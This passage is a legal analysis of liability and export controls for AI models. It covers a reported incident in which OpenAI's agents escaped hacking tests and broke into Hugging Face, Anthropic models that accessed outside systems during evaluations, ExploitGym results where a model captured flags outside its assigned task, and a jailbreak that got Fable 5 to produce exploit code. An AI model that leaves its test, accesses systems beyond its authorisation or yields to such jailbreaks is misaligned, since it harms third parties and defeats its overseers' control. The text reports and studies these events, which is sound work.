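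The damage offences also require intent, either to cause damage under paragraph (A) or to access the computer under paragraph (B). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI and how the case differed from the Morris worm, which he called "also an experiment that escaped the lab". The cases differ because Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers and misjudged only the harm, whereas OpenAI can say that it never intended the access.

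That defence would fail for an employee who saw the agents attacking Hugging Face and chose to let them continue. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The difference matters in criminal law, because missing a warning is carelessness, while ignoring one that showed an attack in progress could support an inference of intent.

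Around the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats both companies' incidents as raising the same question of liability for an autonomous agent. But the answer could depend on the details of the test. If a tester aims a model at a real network that she honestly believes is a simulation, she intends the access and is mistaken only about permission. Her defence is that she never meant to enter a computer without authorisation, a familiar argument about human error that does not depend on the model's autonomy.

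### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A federal appeals court has ruled on whether the maker of an AI agent "accesses" the websites the agent visits. Perplexity, an AI company, sells a browser called Comet with an Assistant that can shop for its user. The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

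On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company could not keep collecting data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even with its users' permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she also ordered Perplexity to destroy the data its agents had obtained, but the appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

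On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the user, not Perplexity, accesses the store. The judges stressed that the Assistant cannot operate entirely on its own because it relies on the user's direction as well as Perplexity's servers. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed this as legally and technically correct. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had already called the trial judge's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the act to agents.

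The ruling is narrower than its reception suggests. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the judges did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss the act requires. They also left open whether a developer might control an agent so closely that the developer is the one accessing a site. The case returned to the trial court. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that in August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless".

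That reasoning would not help OpenAI much. Comet's user chooses the shop and the product, but in the July test OpenAI was both the developer and the only user, so it could not attribute the access to a customer. A court asking who directed the agents would conclude that OpenAI did, but would also find that OpenAI had not directed them to attack Hugging Face. The ruling is more worrying for customers. If a hosted agent breaks into a computer during an ordinary errand, the customer may count as the one who accessed it, despite knowing less about the risk than the developer did. The customer would probably lack the intent needed for a conviction, which would leave the victim without a defendant under the act.

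### Subpoenas and lawsuits

The public legal response to the July intrusion has been mainly civil, and the states have led it. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*), and a coalition of fifteen states demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September, members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive. The Federal Trade Commission is also conducting an inquiry into AI laboratories.

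Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. A separate lawsuit in September sought a court order to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's agents, on the ground that the company is responsible for their conduct. OpenAI called the lawsuit meritless, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

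California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and its two claims avoid the intent problem. One relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other people's systems. The other is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference that affects a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI replied that Attorney General Bonta "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

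The claim about misleading statements is probably the stronger one, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public before the suit. These were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the allegations. The nuisance claim is less certain because the known victims are particular organisations, so the state has to rely largely on the risk to everyone else.

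IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Courts can find more violations than that, for example by counting each person misled. But the injunction would matter more than the penalties, because it would let a judge supervise how OpenAI tests its models.

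### Recklessness, corporate knowledge and negligence

One way to close the gap in criminal law is to make reckless access a crime. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a serious risk, and a company that kept running hacking tests after repeated escapes might well qualify. California says that on 20 September OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped during training, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stopped it. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to everyone, so if Congress lowered the requirement to recklessness, a security researcher whose scanner strayed onto the wrong network could also face prosecution.

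British law has a similar gap. Under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act, recklessness about damage is enough, but the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* therefore asks whether the law should punish people whose negligence or recklessness lets loose a system that can do serious damage online. An offence limited to people who run such systems would not apply to ordinary researchers, but its wording would have to cover what happened in July, when OpenAI was trying to contain its agents.

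Prosecutors could also try to establish the company's state of mind from what its employees collectively knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine different employees' knowledge of transactions that the bank had failed to report. This could show that OpenAI as a whole knew its agents might escape, but not that it intended them to enter Hugging Face. The relevant part of the act requires intent, because Congress deliberately replaced knowledge with intent there.

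Australian law is more promising for prosecutors. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to access data behind an access control system without authorisation. This would cover patient records behind the login of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The defendant must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, but a court can find a company at fault if its corporate culture tolerated the offence or if it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Prosecutors would still have to attribute the access itself to the company, and the code treats the acts of employees, agents and officers as the company's own. Software probably cannot be an "agent" in that sense, but an Australian court would have to decide.

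A victim suing for negligence must show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm, but not that anyone intended or knew about the intrusion. The evidence of foreseeability is good. seldo's *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* cites the ExploitGym paper of May 2026, whose sixteen authors included OpenAI researchers. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, the tokens that prove a successful attack, but only 120 counted because the model had captured the other 90 through flaws outside the assigned task. Attacking the wrong flaw inside a test is less serious than leaving the test, but OpenAI should have learned from it not to rely on an agent staying within its task. OpenAI's statement that every major laboratory has seen the problem also suggests that the harm was foreseeable.

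Negligence suits are a limited way to control dangerous tests. American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss, and Hugging Face's losses were mostly staff time and repair costs. A victim may also prefer to settle privately, particularly if it does business with the laboratory, and then no judge decides what precautions were reasonable. State attorneys general can sue without waiting for a victim, which partly explains why they have taken the lead.

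New legislation could set those precautions in advance, for example by requiring a developer to isolate hacking tests, watch them continuously and stop them automatically when an agent gets out. Regulators could then act on a failed safeguard before an agent reached anyone else's computer, and prosecutors would have to prove only what the company did in its own laboratory. California's SB 53 does not require such precautions. It requires developers to report loss of control of a frontier model if that causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion at Hugging Face caused neither. A comprehensive federal AI bill, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported, was still before Congress in November.

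## How do export controls reach software and research?

Hacking law usually applies after someone has broken into a computer or tried to. Export law applies earlier, because a company must have a licence before it sends a controlled item abroad. Exporting without one can lead to a civil penalty, even for an honest mistake. Software and know-how count as items just as machines do, so export law covers AI models more directly than the nuclear or hacking statutes do.

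### The arms list and the dual-use list

One of the two main US control lists is the Munitions List, which the State Department runs under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. It covers weapons, the technical data needed to design, make or use them, and "defense services", meaning help to foreigners with any of those things. Exporters need permission to send nearly everything on the list, even to most allies.

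BIS, part of the Commerce Department, maintains the list of dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The list has more than 3,000 items, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Each entry has a code, such as 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, or know-how. A D in place of the E would stand for software. The entry also gives the reasons for control, such as national security. Those reasons and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

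The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes items that the State Department exclusively controls and nuclear technology under Part 810. The regulations cover nearly everything else that is in the United States or of American origin, even if it is not on the Commerce Control List. Companies can send unlisted items, known as EAR99, to most places without a licence. An unpublished AI model can therefore be subject to the regulations even if its developer needs no licence for most customers.

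Few entries have concerned AI software. "Neural computers" have been on the list for decades, but the definition requires hardware that imitates neurons, so a model running on ordinary chips does not qualify. In January 2020 BIS added a narrow category of software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and drone images. It listed the software under a temporary series of codes for items awaiting final classification.

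### Weapons uses and "U.S. persons"

A list cannot include every ordinary product that might help someone build a missile, so since the early 1990s BIS has also had catch-all rules. These require a licence to export any item, including an AI model, if the exporter knows that someone will use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that "knowledge" here includes wilful blindness and awareness that such use is highly probable.

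Another rule covers people rather than items. A "U.S. person" (a citizen, a permanent resident, an American company or anyone in the United States) may not support foreign weapons programmes of these kinds without a licence. Support includes any contract, service or job that the person knows may help. An American engineer who used a Chinese open-weight model to help a foreign laboratory design a biological weapon would break this rule, even though no American item had moved.

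The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since widened its rule on U.S. persons beyond weapons of mass destruction. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended the rule to cover support for certain foreign military-intelligence bodies, and in October 2022 BIS used the same power to stop Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Two months later Congress authorised controls on support for foreign military, security or intelligence services more generally. CSET thinks controls on support could be useful when officials cannot define a dangerous model precisely enough to list it. But the rule on U.S. persons does not apply to foreigners abroad working with foreign technology, and the catch-all rules do not apply to a developer with no reason to suspect a weapons use.

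When a company does not know that an export risks a prohibited use, BIS can send it an is-informed letter, a private notice that the export needs a licence because of that risk. Federal regulations allow officials to notify U.S. persons orally if they follow up in writing within two working days. The requirement binds the company at once, with no draft rule or public comment.

The chipmaker Nvidia received such a letter on 26 August 2022. The letter required a licence to send certain chips to China and Russia because officials saw a risk of military use. In April 2025 another letter covered the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the existing limits, and the company said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. The 2018 act exempts most export decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a company challenging a letter in court is largely limited to arguing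 that BIS went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

### What counts as an export

Under the Export Administration Regulations, an export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including an email. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is also an export, called a deemed export, and BIS treats it as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons, so an Indian engineer with a green card does not need a deemed export licence to see source code that might require one for a colleague on a temporary visa.

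Controlled technology can be released without anyone handing over a file, for example when a foreign visitor learns about it by inspecting equipment or through a conversation. Knowingly giving someone a password that unlocks controlled technology requires the same authorisation as giving them the technology. But storing controlled files on a foreign server does not count as an export if the company encrypts them from end to end to the required standard and does not intentionally store them in a country under an American arms embargo.

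The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that machines run. Model weights do not fit well into either kind of code. Giving a foreign employee in San Francisco a copy of the weights is an export if they count as technology, but not if they count as object code. When BIS eventually wrote an entry for weights, it put them under technology, which is the stricter choice for AI companies because they employ many foreign researchers.

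### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions take most academic work outside these rules. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology or software made available to the public without restrictions on its further spread, for instance in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes the results of research in science, engineering or mathematics that the researchers intend, and are free, to publish.

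A conference paper on a cheaper way to train models is the easy case. Researchers can present it at any conference open to the interested public. They can also share it before publication, because the exclusion covers manuscripts sent to foreign co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers with the intention of making the content public if the paper is accepted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that research intended for publication counts as fundamental even if no journal accepts it.

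The exclusion is less secure for authors at an AI company. A company may review a paper to protect its patent rights without losing the exclusion, as long as the delay is temporary. If managers can also veto publication to keep an advantage over competitors, the researchers are not free to publish, and their results fall outside the exclusion until the managers clear them. Anything the company leaves out of the paper, such as the exact settings of a training run, remains subject to the regulations.

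An open-weight release also counts as published, no matter how dangerous the model is. A licence that forbids redistribution, or a form through which the developer approves each download, would weaken the claim that the weights are published, because they would no longer be available to the public without restriction.

BIS has made two exceptions to the rule that publication frees software and technology from export controls. It still controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has controlled files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, even after they are posted online. BIS could make a similar exception for AI model weights, but this would give developers a strong reason to raise free-speech objections.

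Suppose a researcher at an AI company tells a French colleague about a training method that the company intends to keep secret. Neither exclusion applies. Research results that a company decides to keep proprietary are subject to the regulations, so the conversation is an export to France, even if it takes place in a California office. The researcher still needs no licence, because no entry on the list covers general training methods and France is not under an embargo. She might need one to email the method to Iran, or to a Chinese company on the Entity List.

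That answer could change quickly. In November 2018 BIS asked for public comments on emerging technologies it might control, including AI and machine learning, with examples such as reinforcement learning and natural language processing. If BIS listed a training method, telling the French colleague about it might require a licence, but the company could still publish it without one. The 2015 draft rule on intrusion software had the same problem.

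### Ron Fouchier and the H5N1 paper

The Dutch courts have considered how far a research exclusion protects a scientist who wants to publish. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do, and submitted a paper on the work to the American journal *Science*. An American advisory board asked him to remove details that others could use to repeat the work, then withdrew its objection in 2012 after he revised the paper.

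The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the revised manuscript abroad. European Union rules list highly pathogenic bird flu viruses, along with technology for developing or producing them. Like the American rules, they exclude information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Fouchier believed that both exclusions applied, but he requested a licence under protest and received it in April 2012. *Science* published the paper in June.

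Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether Fouchier had needed permission. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled that he had. European law defines basic research as work that is not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim, and the judges thought that making the virus spread through the air was such an aim. Fouchier's techniques were already in the literature, but he had combined them in a new way and obtained a new result, so the paper contained more than public information. The judges also read the exclusions for basic research and public information narrowly because the rules exist to prevent the spread of weapons.

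In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set that ruling aside without deciding who was right. The judges found that Fouchier no longer had a reason to sue because he had received the licence he asked for. The legal question remains open, as it did after *The Progressive* published its hydrogen bomb article.

The two systems differ in their wording. American rules treat a manuscript as published once its authors submit it intending to make it public. The European exclusion requires that the information already be available, so a new finding cannot qualify until somebody has published it, and publishing it requires a licence. The narrow definition of basic research would also matter for AI, because most work on training methods has a practical aim. European AI researchers can publish their papers without licences only because no entry lists their methods, and they would be in Fouchier's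 position if the European Union added one.

### From chips to model weights

American officials began with hardware, which is easier to count and stop at a border than software or research. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and some chip-making equipment. Factories in Taiwan make most such chips, so BIS also used the foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, an item made abroad can be subject to American regulations if it is made with American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on them.

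Nvidia responded by selling modified chips in China, the A800 and H800, that stayed under the limits. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted those chips too. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, she would "control it the very next day". BIS has since both tightened and loosened the controls. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to obtain licences for certain chips going to China, on conditions that include limiting shipments to half of what the maker ships to American customers.

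The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last week of the Biden administration, was officials' first attempt to control general AI models themselves. Its new entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a level that only the largest training runs had reached. It left out models less powerful than the best ones with published weights, since controlling them would achieve little.

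Under the rule, if a foreign company trained such a model abroad in a data centre that relied on controlled American chips, the chips alone would have brought the weights under American law, even if the company's staff and data were also foreign. American rules would have continued to apply wherever the weights went next, and to any version that somebody later fine-tuned.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It left the text in place, so entry 4E091 was still in the regulations in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS removed the entry, along with the provision on foreign-made weights, on 19 November 2026. Unpublished weights remain subject to the regulations in general, and officials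 can still send a developer an is-informed letter.

### Data centres with Chinese customers

The rule that removed the entry on weights dealt with a different gap. A company based in China could not buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that several South-East Asian countries had quickly become leading importers of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the existing restrictions. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

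Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives certain customers access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. These customers are companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS calculates total processing performance by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,832 units per chip, so 758 of these chips exceed the limit.

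The new threshold, equivalent to 758 H100s, is low by the standards of frontier AI. Even at full speed, that many chips would need more than four years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations at which the old entry on model weights began to apply. The threshold therefore also affects Chinese companies that rent chips to train smaller models or to run models they already have. Companies cannot avoid it by splitting the work between sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share resources and workloads. A data centre can serve Chinese customers without a licence if it provides computing only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, and the exporter reports the arrangement.

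The duty starts with the chip seller. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it continues after the sale, so a data-centre operator that later begins serving covered customers above the threshold may need a licence itself. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one. Sellers must ask about the operator's customers, and if the operator cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes the seller knows of a prohibited use.

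The rule applies to chips, and a Chinese company's use of an American model does not by itself require a licence under it. The rule's effect depends on where the hardware is and how much of it the customer can use.

| What a Chinese-headquartered company does | Does the November 2026 data-centre rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Rents 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre | Yes, because the capacity is about 15.8 million units |
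| Rents 500 H100s there and no others | No, because the capacity is about 7.9 million units |
| Rents 1,000 H100s in Texas | No, because nobody has exported the chips |
| Uses a hosted model that runs on chips in the United States | No, for the same reason |
| Uses a model that another firm trains or runs for it on chips in Malaysia | Possibly, if the computing used for it exceeds the threshold |

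The last row is a partial exception. BIS extends the control, in a preamble quoted by Holland & Knight, to data centres whose non-Chinese customers train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. A developer running its model on rented foreign chips may therefore have to account for its Chinese users. The licence would still cover the chips, and the developer could avoid this by serving those users from the United States.

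WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the power to do all this. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over cloud access, which Congress has not passed. A judge deciding the question independently after *Loper Bright* would probably notice that BIS had sought this authority from Congress before claiming to have it.

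BIS has a better argument about chips that are already abroad. The 2018 act covers transfers within a foreign country, including changes in an item's end use, and renting chips to a new kind of customer can plausibly count as such a change. A licence requirement for providing computing as a service is harder to defend. The bureau also claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a Chinese company was a data centre's main remote user, and it has invited companies that broke that rule to report themselves. National Law Review is sceptical of this retroactive reading, and companies that relied on the earlier advice have good reason to doubt it too.

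### Model answers as technical data

Even if a model is on neither list, its answers may contain something that is. Suppose an engineer abroad asks a hosted American model how to apply a heat-resistant coating to the turbine blades of a military jet engine, and the model gives a detailed, accurate method. Sending that method abroad looks like an export of controlled technical data, because the definitions concern what the information is for and do not require a human author. The developer's lack of intent would be a defence to criminal charges, which require a wilful violation, but not necessarily to a civil penalty. AI companies therefore face more risk from this theory than from the similar argument about restricted data, which depends on what the developer had reason to believe.

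The case for applying export controls is strongest when a defence contractor trains a model on its own controlled drawings and foreign staff then ask it questions. The answers would reveal the drawings, and the contractor would know it. For a general model trained on public text, the developer can reply that published information is exempt and that the arms rules exclude general engineering principles taught in schools and universities. That reply fails if the model produces a method that nobody has published. The exclusions protect information that is already public, which a new method is not, even if it was derived from public information.

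The developer could also argue that the customer, not the company, is responsible for the export. That may work when an American customer forwards the AI system's answer abroad, but it is less persuasive when the company's own server sends the answer to a foreign customer who did not already have the information. CSET adds that an American who uses an AI system to help a foreigner improve a weapon is already providing a defence service, even if the AI technology itself is not controlled.

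Export controls on an AI model's answers would be difficult to enforce. A company would have to classify millions of answers before sending them and know each customer's nationality, since an answer to a foreign student in Boston could be a deemed export. In practice, companies can block narrow subjects and certain countries, and officials are more likely to act on a known leak than to demand a licence for ordinary use.

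### The Chinese and European lists

China has gone further than the United States in listing algorithms. In August 2020 its commerce and science ministries revised the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. They added several AI technologies to the licensed group, including speech synthesis and "personalised information push services based on data analysis", a description that fits the system TikTok uses to choose videos. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered a ban on transactions with TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, that would take effect unless it sold the American business. The revised catalogue gave Beijing a say in any sale. When ByteDance moved the American business into a new joint venture in January 2026, it licensed the algorithm instead of selling it.

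The Chinese entry covers commercially valuable know-how with no obvious connection to weapons. It is less strict in practice than its breadth suggests, since Chinese companies have continued to publish the weights of some of the most capable open models.

The European Union's list of controlled dual-use goods has no entry for general AI models or their weights. The list is part of a 2021 regulation, and the European Commission updated it in November 2025 to include advanced computing chips and more chip-making equipment. Russia had blocked agreement on many of these additions in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the Commission made them anyway. The regulation also has a catch-all for unlisted surveillance products. Exporters need a licence if officials tell them that a buyer may use such products for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, and they must report such a use if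 they learn of it themselves.

The European Commission explained in 2024 guidance that EU export controls on cyber-surveillance tools could cover facial and emotion recognition systems specially designed for covert surveillance. A European company may therefore need a licence to sell a foreign police force an AI tool for finding dissidents in stored video, but not to sell the same force a more capable general-purpose model.

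## What happened when export controls were applied to an AI model?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its two newest AI models or releasing them to foreign nationals, even inside the United States. Anthropic had launched the models three days earlier. It could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, and most customers did not get them back until July. The order was an is-informed letter, a kind of private notice the department had sent Nvidia about chips but had never used to cut off access to an AI model.

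### The launch and the letter

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block requests related to hacking. The classifiers were set to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably reach only low-risk material.

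Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past those safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

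The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 the next afternoon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had to apply for an individually validated licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any location or foreign person. According to ABP Live's *The US Commerce Department Just Sent Anthropic A Letter It Can't Ignore*, he warned of criminal and civil penalties and said the requirement would last until further notice, but did not explain why the requirement was necessary. A person close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

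The order covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers. It did not restrict American citizens or permanent residents, but they lost access to the models too, because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was evaluating the two models when it lost access.

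### Two accounts of the danger

The fullest on-the-record account from the government's side came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the control when he refused. Sacks denied that the control was linked to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

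Other parts of the official case rest on unnamed sources. Senior White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them, but Nolan's source said the company had not been told earlier of a national security threat. Semafor's sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not find out what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with it. Two weeks later, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described a different worry, that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

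Anthropic replied on the evening of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow, amounting to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The company said the vulnerabilities were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It also said outside and government testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic thought no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling a model over one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

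That first statement did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic disclosed it on 30 June and reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. If the results are right, foreigners who lost access to this jailbreak could get the same capability elsewhere.

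The government may have been worried about the capability of the model itself, in which case a small hole in its safeguards mattered because someone might find a larger one. An unnamed official told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded the capability level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests that officials could apply. They could ask whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, as Anthropic urged, or they could treat a sensitive capability as sufficient reason for controls. Hoefer takes the second test seriously because a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread. That argument is strongest for published weights, because a developer can shut down a hosted model, though it cannot undo what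 users have already learned from it.

### Easing and withdrawal

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick partly lifted the restriction on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that adequate safeguards were in place for trusted partners. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Semafor counted more than 100 American institutions on the list, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed under the original restriction.

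The US withdrew its export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on 30 June. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power to test them. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

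Anthropic also changed the product, working with the government to train a classifier that it says blocks more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. The classifier interrupts ordinary coding work more often than before. The 99 per cent figure covers only that technique, but Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

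### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. One is a BIS regulation on military intelligence, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because there is an unacceptable risk that the item will serve military intelligence in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus countries under the strictest American controls, such as Iran and North Korea. The regulation is aimed at the intelligence branches of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. BIS presumes that it will refuse any licence.

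This regulation would support a letter about the GRU, but Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners, including Canadian programmers and French hospitals. The government's best explanation is the risk of diversion, since a Russian officer could open an account in Paris under a false name and Anthropic couldn't tell him from a real Parisian. But the same risk applies to almost any online service, and an officer with false papers could as easily claim to be American. The regulation's phrase "specific exports" also suggests identifiable transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce had mostly used such letters for chip exports to particular parties in China, and calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

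The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, comes from the 2018 export act. In FindLaw's text, it directs the Commerce Secretary to control emerging and foundational technologies "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" and allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. Subsection (a) requires several agencies to take part in identifying these technologies and the public to have a chance to comment. The agencies must consider how far the technology has developed abroad and whether controls would slow its spread. Anthropic's evidence about Kimi K2.7 would therefore have been relevant under the statute that Lutnick cited.

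In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through this process and, if not, on what basis it could skip it. Congress attached interim controls to technologies already identified, so the more natural reading is that they fill the time between identifying a technology and writing a full rule, though officials could answer that they are meant for emergencies. BIS's 2018 request for comments on AI concerned only broad fields.

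### Did customers receive an export?

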